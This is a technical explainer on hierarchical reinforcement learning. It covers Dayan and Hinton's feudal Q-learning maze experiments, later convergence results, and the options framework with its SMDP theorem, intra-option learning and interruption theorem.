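# Feudal and option-based hierarchical reinforcement learning: from Dayan and Hinton's managers to h-DQN, FeUdal Networks and HIRO

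## What is temporal abstraction in reinforcement learning for?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. In the standard form, the program makes a new decision at every time step. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds a higher level that decides what to do over many time steps, while a lower level works out how to do it. It relies on temporal abstraction, which means choosing, learning about or planning with a stretch of behaviour that lasts many time steps as if it were one unit. People also make decisions on several timescales. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, points out that a person moves muscles every few milliseconds and, on the same day, picks a lunch and plans a career.

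### The basic vocabulary

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a *state* $S_t$ (such as a robot's joint angles or the pixels of a game screen) and picks an *action* $A_t$. The environment then returns a number, the *reward* $R_{t+1}$, and a new state. An action that lasts a single time step is a *primitive action*. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, which are separate attempts that each end, like games of chess.

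The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, delaying a reward by 100 steps cuts its weight to about 37% of what it was, and delaying it by 1,000 steps cuts it to about 0.004%.

A *value function* $v_\pi(s)$ gives the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The *Q-value* $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same thing for an agent that first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could behave perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in every state. Q-learning estimates those values from experience. After each step it forms a new estimate of the return, $y$, from one real reward and the agent's current guess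 about everything after it:

$$y = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S_{t+1},a')$$

It then moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new one:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,y$$ To keep trying things, the agent usually acts *ε-greedily*: with a small probability ε it takes a random action, and otherwise the one that looks best.

*On-policy* methods learn about the policy the agent is currently following, while *off-policy* methods learn about one policy from experience that a different or older one collected. Q-learning is off-policy because its update assumes the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next. An off-policy agent can therefore keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that it samples at random and learns from many times. *Policy gradient* methods instead adjust the policy's own parameters in the direction that raises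 the expected return. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network takes the state as input and outputs Q-values or action probabilities. DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind applied to Atari games, combines such a network with Q-learning and a replay buffer.

### Why long tasks with rare rewards are hard

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows the difficulty with a toy problem. A diver starts in the top left cell of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Each action takes her one row down and one column to the left or right, so an episode lasts exactly $N$ steps. A chest sits in the bottom right corner, and she opens it only if she goes right at every step. Suppose it holds treasure that gives a reward of 1. Each step right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$.

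A diver who moves at random reaches the chest with probability $(1/2)^N$, so she needs $2^N$ episodes on average. That is about a thousand for $N = 10$, a million for $N = 20$ and 1.1 quadrillion for $N = 50$ (the paper's "over a quintillion" is a slip). Learning doesn't help her before the first success and, if anything, hurts, because all she can learn about going right is that it is penalized. Osband and colleagues show that learning time still grows as $2^N$ when the agent randomly perturbs the best-looking action, as ε-greedy does. The pattern also appears outside toy problems. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) likens a similar chain of states to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for this kind of difficulty.

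Credit for the treasure also has to travel back to the diver's first step. With a table of Q-values and one-step updates made in the order of experience, the first success raises only the value of the last move, the second raises the value of the move before that, and so on. The diver needs $N$ successes before any of the treasure's value reaches her starting cell. A replay buffer reduces the number of dives she needs, since she can repeat the updates from memory, but the value still passes through $N$ estimates, each of which can add its own error.

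Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated this second problem with a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states, and in each state one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They supplied data that covered the states and actions evenly, so exploration played no part. They trained DQN with the one-step update and with a 64-step update, which adds up 64 real rewards before it relies on a guess. In a lock of 4,096 states, value passes through about 4,096 guesses with the one-step update and 64 with the 64-step update. As the lock grew from 256 states to 4,096, the one-step agent's performance fell faster than the 64-step agent's. Its Q-values were also much less accurate, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning rates did little or nothing to fix this.

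None of the remedies so far involves a hierarchy. The agent with the 64-step update is still a *flat agent*, meaning it has a single policy over primitive actions. The diver can also learn the best policy within $N$ episodes without a hierarchy, if she assumes that the chest holds treasure until she has looked inside. A flat agent with ε-greedy exploration and one-step updates is therefore a weak baseline for a hierarchical agent.

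Remedies that keep the policy flat have limits, though. Park and colleagues also trained four standard methods on simulated robot tasks, using fixed datasets of up to one billion steps, about a thousand times the usual size. No method solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving a set of cubes one after another. Scaling one of the methods up to a network of 591 million parameters didn't change this. Multi-step updates helped on many tasks, but on the cube task Park and colleagues found it hard to score above zero without splitting the policy into one part that picks an intermediate state and another that reaches it. Even the split agents did not master all four tasks.

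*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) suggests that a single policy struggles with distant goals partly because the signal linking the policy to its goal weakens as the goal gets further away. On this account, the policy then fits accidental features of the state and neglects the goal.

### Choosing behaviours and setting targets

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hypothetical controller that acts every 0.03 seconds, or 2,000 times a minute. A higher level that chose something new every 50 steps would make only 40 decisions in that minute. Its problem is much shorter, provided that the lower level can carry out what it chooses.

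What the higher level chooses depends on the design. In the *options* framework of 1999, it chooses among behaviours called options, each of which is a policy with rules for where it may start and when it stops. An office robot might have options for going through the nearest door, climbing stairs and grasping a cup. The higher level can learn when to use each option without modelling how it works.

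In the *feudal* design, which Dayan and Hinton introduced in 1992, the higher level sets a target, or *subgoal*, and the lower level finds a way to reach it. For the same robot, a subgoal would be "be at this spot in the corridor". In modern versions, the lower level is usually one policy that takes the subgoal as an extra input. It learns from an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent generates internally for reaching the subgoal. The environment gives the *extrinsic reward* for the task itself.

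When a task calls for new behaviour, a higher level with eight options can only recombine those eight. A higher level that sets targets can set one it has never used before, and the lower level may reach it because it has practised on nearby targets. But a designer must choose the *subgoal space*, the set of vectors or symbols from which the targets come, or the agent must learn it. Floor-plan coordinates are easy for a person to read, but a subgoal in a learned space is a list of unlabelled numbers.

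The two designs are less distinct than their history suggests. Klissarov and colleagues describe both in terms of options by giving each option an identifier, which can be a number on a list, a goal, a point in a continuous space or a sentence. On that view, a feudal lower level is a set of options, one for each subgoal.

### The claimed benefits

If the diver with $N = 50$ has two ready-made behaviours, ten steps right and ten steps left, she makes five choices per dive instead of fifty. Choosing at random, she then reaches the chest once in 32 dives on average. This illustrates the simplest form of the claim about *exploration*, that an agent gets further by committing to a coherent stretch of behaviour than by acting randomly at each step. Klissarov and colleagues add that subgoals can be easier to reach than the final goal, and that searching over coarse choices covers more ground than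 searching over fine ones. The claim about *credit assignment* also follows from the smaller number of choices, since the treasure's value has to propagate back through only five of them.

The example favours hierarchy. In the original problem, the button that means "right" differs from cell to cell, and the diver has to learn which is which. Supplying her with a behaviour that reliably goes right for ten steps therefore gives her most of what she was supposed to learn.

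Other claimed benefits include transfer and planning. *Transfer* means that a behaviour learned in one place is useful in another. For example, a robot that can open doors doesn't have to relearn the motor control in each new building. In *planning*, an agent computes ahead with a model of the environment. A model that predicts where a whole behaviour will end covers the same distance in fewer predictions, so fewer errors accumulate. Klissarov and colleagues regard planning as linked to the first three benefits, because better exploration and reusable behaviours yield better models, which in turn improve both.

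The last claimed benefit is *interpretability*. A person can follow steps such as "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor", and can correct a robot that has chosen badly, but would learn very little from a log of joint forces. Klissarov and colleagues grant that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour that people can interpret. Their example also depends on the steps having names, which learned subgoal vectors lack.

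These are all hypotheses about particular systems, and evidence for one does not support the others. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), for example, found that hierarchy made training only modestly easier than it was for a flat agent with equally good experience.

### The price

A fixed menu of longer behaviours may be unable to express the best policy, although primitive actions alone always can. If the diver's two behaviours were "five steps right, then five left" and "ten steps left", no amount of practice would get her to the chest. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors that meets a stuck door. The door would open with a push and a jiggle, but the skill doesn't include one, so the robot fails where a flat agent could in time have learned to open it. A designer can guard against this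 by leaving the primitive actions on the higher level's menu. This makes the best policy available again, but the higher level has more to choose from and so loses some of the benefit of using longer behaviours.

An agent that commits to a behaviour makes fewer decisions and so uses less computation on them, but it is slower to react when something changes halfway through.

If a person designs the hierarchy, their knowledge spares the agent from having to discover it. If the agent has to discover it, Klissarov and colleagues warn, discovery can take more experience and computation than a flat agent would need to solve the whole task. They describe a three-way trade-off between final performance, experience and computation, in which hierarchical agents typically give up a little performance to learn from less experience. An agent that faces many related tasks can reuse the hierarchy across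 them, and one that starts from existing data or a pretrained model can avoid part of the discovery. An agent with a single task and no prior knowledge benefits only if the hierarchy saves more experience or computation on that task than it took to discover.

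## How did the first feudal system work?

Dayan and Hinton designed the hierarchy of the first feudal system by hand, so the system didn't have to discover it. They presented the system in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* at the NIPS conference in 1992 and published the paper in the proceedings a year later. The agent has to find a goal in a maze without knowing in advance where the goal is. A *manager* at each level sets tasks for the sub-managers below it, rewards or punishes them, and has a super-manager above it. Each manager is a table of Q-values for one region of the maze.

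Earlier researchers had tried related arrangements. Jameson (1990), in *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*, studied a controller with a slow higher level and a fast lower one. In one version, the higher level sent target trajectories, the lower level learned to follow them, and together they balanced a pole for long periods. Singh (1992), in *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, had separate modules learn simple tasks and another component choose among them. Dayan and Hinton studied the converse case, in which each region has exactly one sub-manager, so a manager chooses the task but not which sub-manager performs it.

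### A maze cut into quarters

Dayan and Hinton illustrate the design with a maze of 8 by 8 squares with a U-shaped barrier. Level 0 is the whole maze. Level 1 divides it into quarters, level 2 divides each quarter into four, and level 3 consists of the single squares. Each region at levels 0 to 2 has its own manager.

A manager can give five commands. North, South, East and West mean "move to the neighbouring region on that side", and \* means "search for the goal within this region". The manager of the whole maze is always under the search command, since the maze has no neighbouring regions. Managers at the lowest level can only order one-square moves, because the agent can't search inside a single square.

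| Level | Managers | Command from above | Choices | Q-values at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | search only | four directions or search | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | four directions or search | four directions or search | 400 |
| 2 | 16 | four directions or search | four one-square moves | 1,280 |

The last column follows from each manager keeping one Q-value for every combination of the agent's current sub-region (one of four), the command the manager has received and the choice it can make. A level 1 manager therefore needs 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 values. The full hierarchy has 1,700, whereas a flat Q-learner needs only 64 × 4 = 256, so any advantage of the feudal system doesn't come from having fewer values to learn.

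### One command on its way down

Dayan and Hinton label each region with its level and two coordinates. The second coordinate counts rows from the south. Suppose the agent is on square 3-(6,6). That square belongs to the level 2 region 2-(3,3), which belongs to the northern quarter 1-(2,2).

The level 0 manager receives only the agent's quarter, 1-(2,2), and orders a move South. The manager of that quarter must then get the agent across its southern border, into either 2-(3,2) or 2-(4,2). Its Q-values estimate the path length for each choice, so lower is better. It could send the agent straight South into 2-(3,2), or first sideways into 2-(4,3) and then South, which might be the better route around a wall. It usually takes the choice with the lowest Q-value, but sometimes picks others under a *softmax* rule, which gives choices with lower Q-values a higher probability.

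Say it picks South. That command goes to the manager of 2-(3,3), which looks up its own Q-values for "agent on this square, command South" and chooses a one-square move. If no wall is in the way, two steps South complete the command. The first step takes the agent to 3-(6,5), still inside 2-(3,3), so the managers above keep their commands. The second takes it to 3-(6,4), which is in a new level 2 region and a new quarter. Control then returns to the top, and the level 0 manager chooses again. A command therefore lasts until the agent leaves the region, but Dayan and Hinton add a time-out for impossible commands, such as searching for the goal in the wrong part of the maze.

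### Which transitions count

After each step, the system considers every level at which the agent's location has changed. It updates the Q-values at such a level only if the transition matches what the managers ordered at all lower levels. Dayan and Hinton state the rule in words. In the notation of ordinary Q-learning, it comes to roughly this:

$$Q(x,g,u) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,g,u) + \alpha\left[c + \min_{u'} Q(x',g,u')\right]$$

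Here $x$ is the sub-region the agent was in, $g$ the command from above, $u$ the command the manager gave, $c$ the length of the path and $x'$ the new sub-region. The minimum replaces the usual maximum because the values are costs, and it is omitted once the agent has fulfilled $g$.

In the example, the first step changes only the finest level, so only the manager of 2-(3,3) learns from it. The second step fulfils the commands at every level, and all three managers learn.

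Suppose the manager of the quarter had ordered the sideways move into 2-(4,3), but the agent had moved South into 2-(3,2) instead. The agent would have left the quarter on the side that the level 0 manager ordered, but neither that manager nor the manager of the quarter would learn from the transition, because the lowest manager had disobeyed. Without this restriction, the manager of the quarter would credit its sideways order with a result that came from disobeying it.

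### Reward hiding and information hiding

The same example illustrates *reward hiding*, the first of the paper's two principles. A manager rewards a sub-manager in full for carrying out its command, whether or not this helps the manager with its own task. A sub-manager that disobeys gets nothing, even if the result happens to be what the manager needed.

Reward hiding helps early in training, when the top level of the hierarchy has not yet learned where the goal is and most of its commands are useless for finding it. If the lower levels' reward depended on the goal, they would learn almost nothing until the agent happened to reach it. Under reward hiding, they are rewarded for carrying out commands, so they can become competent at moving between regions before the agent has reached the goal even once.

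However, the lower levels practise everything their managers might order, useful or not. Dayan and Hinton concede that this can be very inefficient on some tasks, but expect the design to suit environments where the tasks change. An experiment in Manenti and Iannelli's *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the concession. They trained a two-level feudal agent in a small grid world, and it learned faster when the lower level also received some of the extrinsic reward. But the goal stayed in one place during that test, and general competence is least useful when the goal is fixed. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also relaxes the rule that the lower level is rewarded only for obeying its manager.

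*Information hiding* works in both directions. A sub-manager doesn't know what task its manager received from above, and a super-manager doesn't know how its manager fulfilled a command. Each manager also sees the agent's position only in as much detail as its own choices require. It does need to know when a command has been fulfilled and roughly what the cost was.

This keeps each manager's problem small. The level 0 manager distinguishes only four locations, although the maze has 64 squares. But a sub-manager with information about the larger task could sometimes take a shortcut that its manager hasn't learned. Dayan and Hinton reply that if every sub-manager had all the information available above it, each would face a problem as large as the original, and the hierarchy would serve no purpose. Many later systems also give up part of this rule. HIRO's higher level, for instance, receives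 the full state.

The lower levels don't need to understand a command in advance. Dayan and Hinton remark that, after learning, what a task means to a component is how the task influences its choices further down. The maze commands are still readable because a designer has fixed what counts as fulfilling "South", but readability becomes more of a problem when the commands are learned vectors.

### The maze experiment

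For the main experiment, Dayan and Hinton used a similar maze of 32 by 32 squares. They compared the feudal system with standard one-step Q-learning, first on finding the goal and then on finding it again after they moved it. At intervals during 500 learning iterations, they measured the number of steps to the goal, averaged over all starting squares.

The feudal system was slower than the flat agent at first. The higher levels learned nothing from many of its early steps because those steps didn't carry out their orders, and the system also had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong places. It later overtook the flat agent and learned much more quickly how to reach the goal. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to exploration, because once a high-level manager favours a distant part of the maze, it can send the agent there directly, without a detailed search of everything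 on the way. In mazes of different sizes, the feudal system seemed to overtake the flat agent after fewer iterations as the task got harder.

The pattern was similar after the goal moved. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location, but its lower levels could still navigate, and it then explored efficiently. A flat agent's Q-values describe only the way to one target, whereas the feudal system had also learned moves it didn't currently need, such as crossing between two quarters that weren't on the way to the goal. It learned these without building an explicit map or a model of what each action does.

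At first, learning happened only at the bottom, because the update rule keeps a high-level manager from learning from a transition until the levels below obey. Later, the highest levels learned good commands and began to guide the lower ones. Dayan and Hinton think this top-down phase generally helped, because the coarser levels have far fewer states to learn about.

The learned behaviour wasn't always optimal. On square 3-(8,5) of the smaller maze, the agent tended to go North when South would have been better. The square is in the bottom row of a northern quarter, next to the border. The level 0 manager has one set of preferences for all 16 squares of a quarter, so it can't choose differently for the squares where another exit is closer. Dayan and Hinton attributed such errors to the way they had divided the space.

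Dayan and Hinton also advise caution about the comparison, because they made little effort to tune the learning parameters. One-step Q-learning is also a weak baseline, so we can't tell from the experiment how the feudal system would have done against a stronger flat agent. The results are still reasonable evidence that the lower levels learned something reusable, since that would explain both the system's speed late in the first task and its recovery on the second.

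### What the design depends on

The quartering suits a maze because neighbouring squares are mostly a step apart. Dayan and Hinton call the exact division fairly arbitrary, but warn that the system would perform poorly if a high-level region didn't cover connected areas at the levels below. Many tasks have no obvious spatial layout to divide. The commands and the conditions for rewarding them are also fixed in advance, so the survey *Reinforcement Learning* by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) treats feudal Q-learning as a case of switching among given behaviours. With only five commands, the 1992 system is closer to choosing from a fixed set of options than its modern descendants are.

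Dayan and Hinton suggested a way to loosen this. Managers could record the transitions the agent experiences and use the observed next states as goals for their sub-managers. Managers would only need to reward the same transition consistently.

Dayan and Hinton considered another problem more serious. Q-learning assumes the *Markov* property, which means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A coarse view breaks this assumption. If a wall runs through a quarter, "South" might take two steps from one side of the wall and thirty from the other, or be impossible. The level 0 manager receives the same state in all of these cases, so it averages over situations that call for different commands. They say this can make a problem insoluble, and suggest combining their system with a method by Moore and Atkeson that detects such places and divides them more finely.

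### Later theory

The original paper does not prove that the levels converge when they learn together. They may not, because a command that fails early in training may work later, once the lower level has improved. In effect, the higher level's environment keeps changing, a problem called *non-stationarity*.

In *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies* (2023), Carvalho, Melo and Santos treated a two-level hierarchy as two linked decision problems. They showed that the higher level's problem changes smoothly with the lower level's policy, so if that policy converges, the higher level's problem does too. Q-learning at the higher level then also converges, provided that it keeps trying every command in every state. The argument extends to any number of levels.

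Manenti and Iannelli proved convergence for two levels whose Q-values change at the same time and affect each other. Their proof requires the higher level's learning rate to shrink faster than the lower level's, so that in the long run the lower level adapts to commands that barely change. In their grid world, raising the higher level's rate sped up learning, but raising it too far could keep the agent from reaching the best policy. They also repeated the moved-goal test, this time comparing the pretrained agent with a feudal agent that started from scratch. The pretrained agent converged in about 6,816 episodes, 21% fewer than the roughly 8,620 the new agent needed. But the pretrained agent had already spent 5,000 episodes on the first goal, so pretraining helps mainly when both goals have to be learned anyway.

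Convergence does not guarantee fast learning. In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) bounded the number of episodes a two-level agent needs when both levels learn in parallel. For tasks with rare rewards, their bound is lower than a comparable flat algorithm's by a factor equal to the number of high-level states, such as rooms in a building. In tests with up to 18 by 18 rooms, the number of episodes the hierarchical algorithm needed grew only with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat algorithm became too slow to run at 11 by 11 rooms.

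Much of that saving comes from an assumption that the 1992 system doesn't satisfy. Jonsson and colleagues assume that movement works the same way inside every room, so the agent learns about all of them from each step. Dayan and Hinton's managers each learned their own region separately. The guarantee also holds only if a lower level that nearly solves its subtask ends up nearly where a perfect one would. If a room has one exit worth 1 and another worth 0.99, a lower level that takes the second exit scores almost perfectly but leaves the agent in a different place. Even when the conditions hold, the agent converges to the best policy that the hierarchy can express, which is usually not the best overall.

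In all three analyses the higher level sees the full state, so none of these results removes the worry about the coarse view. Jonsson and colleagues list decisions based on high-level states alone as a problem for future work. The difficulty, which Dayan and Hinton also described, is that knowing which room the agent is in doesn't determine where in the room the next subtask begins.

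## What is an option, and what does the options framework prove?

Dayan and Hinton designed their commands for a maze. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) looked more generally for the smallest change to ordinary reinforcement learning that lets an agent treat a stretch of behaviour as a single choice. They proposed the option, which can take the place of an action in the standard equations, so most of the existing theory carries over.

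### The definition

An option consists of:

- an *initiation set* $\mathcal{I}$, the states in which the agent may start it;
- a *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$, which picks the primitive actions while the option runs;
- a *termination function* $\beta(s)$, the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in state $s$.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot docks with its battery charger. The initiation set contains the states where the charger is in sight. The termination function is 1 once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A programmer then only has to write a docking policy for states where the charger is visible.

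A primitive action is also an option, one that always picks the same action and has $\beta = 1$ everywhere, so it stops after one step. An agent can therefore choose between "one step left" and "dock", and the same equations cover both. Earlier planning research used *macros*, which are fixed sequences of actions. An option is more flexible because its policy selects each action based on the current state, so a robot that skids can steer to the charger from wherever it ends up.

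An option is *Markov* if its policy and termination function depend only on the current state. A Markov option can't have a time-out like the one Dayan and Hinton used for impossible commands, because the state doesn't include how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow *semi-Markov* options, whose decisions may depend on anything that has happened since the option started, but nothing before.

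The higher level is a policy over options, $\mu(o \mid s)$. It picks an option and, when that option stops, picks another. Klissarov and colleagues call this *call-and-return*.

### Why options turn one decision problem into another

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a decision problem in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A *semi-Markov decision process* (SMDP) is similar, but its actions can last different numbers of steps. Sutton and colleagues' first theorem is that an MDP with a fixed set of options, each of which runs until it stops, is an SMDP. Planning and learning methods that already existed for SMDPs therefore apply to options.

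The proof shows that an MDP with options has everything an SMDP needs. The states are those of the MDP, and the choices are the options. An SMDP also needs, for each choice in each state, an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over where the choice ends and how long it takes. Suppose the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$. The environment is Markov, and the option's rules are fixed and use no history from before the option started. The probabilities of everything that happens until the option stops therefore depend only on $s$ and $o$, so both quantities are well defined.

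Sutton and colleagues say that the result follows almost immediately from the definitions. Ronald Parr had proved a very similar result in his 1998 doctoral thesis. Both conditions matter, because non-stationarity returns if an option's policy is still changing, and Klissarov and colleagues point out that the SMDP description no longer applies if the agent can abandon an option halfway.

Although the theorem doesn't show it, the agent's behaviour is usually not Markov when viewed one step at a time, because its next action depends on the option it is following as well as on the state. For example, a robot holding a cup just above a table may be picking it up or putting it down. This doesn't affect the higher level, which makes decisions only when an option has stopped.

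### Predicting the outcome of an option

To plan with an option, an agent has to predict how much reward it will collect on the way and where it will end up. The reward model is

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}\right]$$

for an option that starts in $s$ at time $t$ and lasts $k$ steps, where $k$ may be random. The transition model is

$$p(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, P(s',k \mid s,o)$$

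Here $P(s',k \mid s,o)$ is the probability that the option stops in $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. The transition model discounts each outcome according to how long the option takes to reach it, so with $\gamma$ below 1 its values add up to less than 1 and it is not a probability distribution.

A *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The one for the best policy over a set of options $\mathcal{O}$ is

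$$V^*_{\mathcal{O}}(s) = \max_{o}\left[r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\, V^*_{\mathcal{O}}(s')\right]$$

where the maximum is over the options the agent may start in $s$. The discount factor doesn't appear separately because the transition model already contains it. $V^*_{\mathcal{O}}$ is the best the agent can do with this set of options. It equals the best possible value overall if the set includes every primitive action, and may be lower if it doesn't.

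An agent can solve the equation by *value iteration*. It starts with a guess at every state's value, computes the right-hand side from those guesses, uses the results as its new guesses and repeats. Each update of a single state's value is called a *backup*.

An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10. Each step moves it one cell to the right, and the tenth step gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and all value estimates start at 0. With primitive actions, the first round of backups gives cell 9 a value of 1, the second gives cell 8 a value of 0.9, and so on, until the tenth gives cell 0 a value of $0.9^9 \approx 0.387$.

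Now give the agent two options of five steps each, "go from cell 0 to cell 5" and "go from cell 5 to cell 10":

| Option | Reward model | Transition model |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 to cell 5 | 0 | $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$ |
| Cell 5 to cell 10 | $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$ | $0.9^5$, but the episode ends there, so no later value counts |

The first round of backups gives cell 5 a value of 0.656. The second gives cell 0 a value of $0.590 \times 0.656 \approx 0.387$. The answer is the same, since $0.9^5 \times 0.9^4 = 0.9^9$, but computing it takes two rounds of backups instead of ten.

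Precup, Sutton and Singh proved in *Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options* that models combine this way in general. If the agent follows option $a$ and then option $b$, the reward model of the pair is $a$'s reward model plus $b$'s reward model weighted by $a$'s transition model. In the corridor, this gives a single ten-step option with a reward model of 0.387, and the agent can then value cell 0 in one backup.

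Precup and colleagues also proved that value iteration with options converges, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most a fixed factor below 1. In the corridor, this factor is 0.9 for one-step actions and about 0.59 for options that always last five steps. The factor depends on the shortest option in the set, so if the designer keeps the primitive actions, the guaranteed factor is 0.9 again. Any further speed-up then depends on the task, and Sutton and colleagues cite work in which extra options slowed planning.

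If the models are accurate, the agent's plan is worth exactly what the agent calculates. Sutton and colleagues contrast this with planning methods that merge states, which generally can't guarantee it. Merging states gives the agent the same coarse view that caused problems for Dayan and Hinton's higher managers. Planning with options shortens the sequence of decisions and keeps states distinct, but the agent still needs a value for every state in which it might have to choose.

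### The four rooms

Sutton and colleagues tested the framework on a grid of four rooms connected by narrow hallways. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. Each room has two options, one for each hallway it opens onto, and each option takes the agent to its hallway from anywhere in the room. The discount factor is 0.9, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1.

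In the first experiment, the agent had accurate models of all eight hallway options, and the goal was in a hallway. After two rounds of value iteration with primitive actions, most states still had a value of zero. With hallway options, the first round gave accurate values to every state in the two rooms next to the goal, and the second did so for the rest of the grid, giving the agent a complete and optimal policy. Each round also took less computation, because the agent compared only two options per state instead of four actions, and each option's model usually had only two possible outcomes.

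This was a favourable case because some options already ended at the goal. Sutton and colleagues then moved the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could no longer solve the task, so they added the primitive actions. Accurate values spread one cell at a time for two rounds, then a room at a time once they reached a hallway. By the fourth round, the values were close to correct everywhere.

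In a second experiment, the agent had no models and had to learn from experience. It used a version of Q-learning that makes one update each time an option stops. If option $o$ started in $s$, ran for $k$ steps, collected discounted reward $r$ and ended in $s'$, the new estimate is

$$y = r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

and the rest of the update is the same as in ordinary Q-learning. The values converge to those of the best policy over the given options, under conditions similar to the usual ones.

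Agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner than the flat agent, even in the first episode. An agent that has not yet found reward has no value to pass back, so this early advantage must have come from exploration. When the goal was in a hallway, the advantage lasted throughout the experiment. When the goal was inside a room, the agent that had only hallway options did worst in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while walking between hallways. The agent with both options and primitive actions avoided this problem, but its advantage over the flat agent was smaller than when the goal was in a hallway.

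As in the diver example, the ready-made behaviours supplied much of what the flat agent had to learn, and the experiments leave out the work needed to obtain them.

### Learning from every step

The update above wastes experience, because an option that runs for fifty steps provides one training example, and only for that option. Sutton and colleagues therefore developed *intra-option learning*, which learns from each step within an option.

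Suppose the agent in the corridor takes a single step from cell 2 to cell 3. An option that heads for cell 5 from any earlier cell would have chosen the same action, so the step is also evidence about that option, even if the agent was following a different one. On arriving in cell 3, the option would either continue or stop. The new estimate covers both possibilities:

$$y = R_{t+1} + \gamma\left[(1-\beta(S_{t+1}))\,Q(S_{t+1},o) + \beta(S_{t+1})\max_{o'}Q(S_{t+1},o')\right]$$

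The agent applies this update to every option that would have chosen the action it took. This is a form of off-policy learning. Sutton and colleagues proved that the values converge to the correct ones whichever options the agent runs, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. The proof covers Markov options with deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state.

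In the four-rooms gridworld, an agent using intra-option learning learned the values of the hallway options while taking random primitive actions and never selecting a hallway option. In another test, the agent had to learn the options' reward and transition models. Intra-option learning was significantly faster than waiting for each option to finish, even when the slower method averaged all its samples, which should give it its best possible performance.

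The same idea lets an agent improve the options themselves. The designer gives an option a *subgoal* by assigning a number to each state where the option can end, based on how desirable it is to end there. For a hallway option, the target hallway is worth 1 and the room's other exit is worth 0. The agent learns the option's policy by Q-learning, treating that number as the value of the final state. An agent that moved at random in the four rooms learned good values for all eight hallway subgoals from the same stream of experience.

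Unlike in feudal reward hiding, the option's return includes the environment's reward along the way as well as the value of the final state, so an option for reaching a hallway would learn to avoid a patch of floor that gives negative reward. In the experiment, however, all rewards along the way were zero. Sutton and colleagues assumed that the subgoals were given and left open where they come from.

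### Interrupting an option

Call-and-return execution forces the agent to follow each option until it terminates, even if a better one becomes available. Suppose the agent follows a policy $\mu$ over options and has learned its values. Partway through option $o$, in state $s$, it can compare $Q_\mu(s,o)$, the value of continuing, with $V_\mu(s)$, the value of choosing afresh. If it stops the option and chooses again whenever continuing is worth less, it does at least as well from every state as it would by always finishing its options, and strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting. This result is called the *interruption theorem*.

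The proof compares the old agent with one that applies the new rule only to its first option and finishes every later one. The two behave identically unless the first option reaches a state where the rule applies. There, the old agent continues, with expected return $Q_\mu(s,o)$, while the other chooses a new option, with the larger expected return $V_\mu(s)$. Using the rule for one option therefore never lowers the expected return. The same argument applies to the second option, the third and so on, and in the limit the agent uses the rule for every option.

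Sutton and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a navigation task on a continuous plane, where each primitive action moves the agent 0.01 units in any direction. The agent has seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark and works only within a certain distance of it. One landmark is the goal, and the best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. An agent that interrupts its options can turn toward the next landmark before reaching the current one, and it needs 474 steps. The best route with primitive actions takes 425, so interruption recovers 126 of the 175 steps lost by going from landmark to landmark.

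In another task, the agent has to move a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1. The other brings it to rest at position 2, but can start only beyond position 0.5. If the agent finishes the first option before starting the second, it has to brake almost to a standstill and accelerate again, and the whole task takes more than 200 steps. If it can interrupt the first option to start the second, the task takes only 121 steps.

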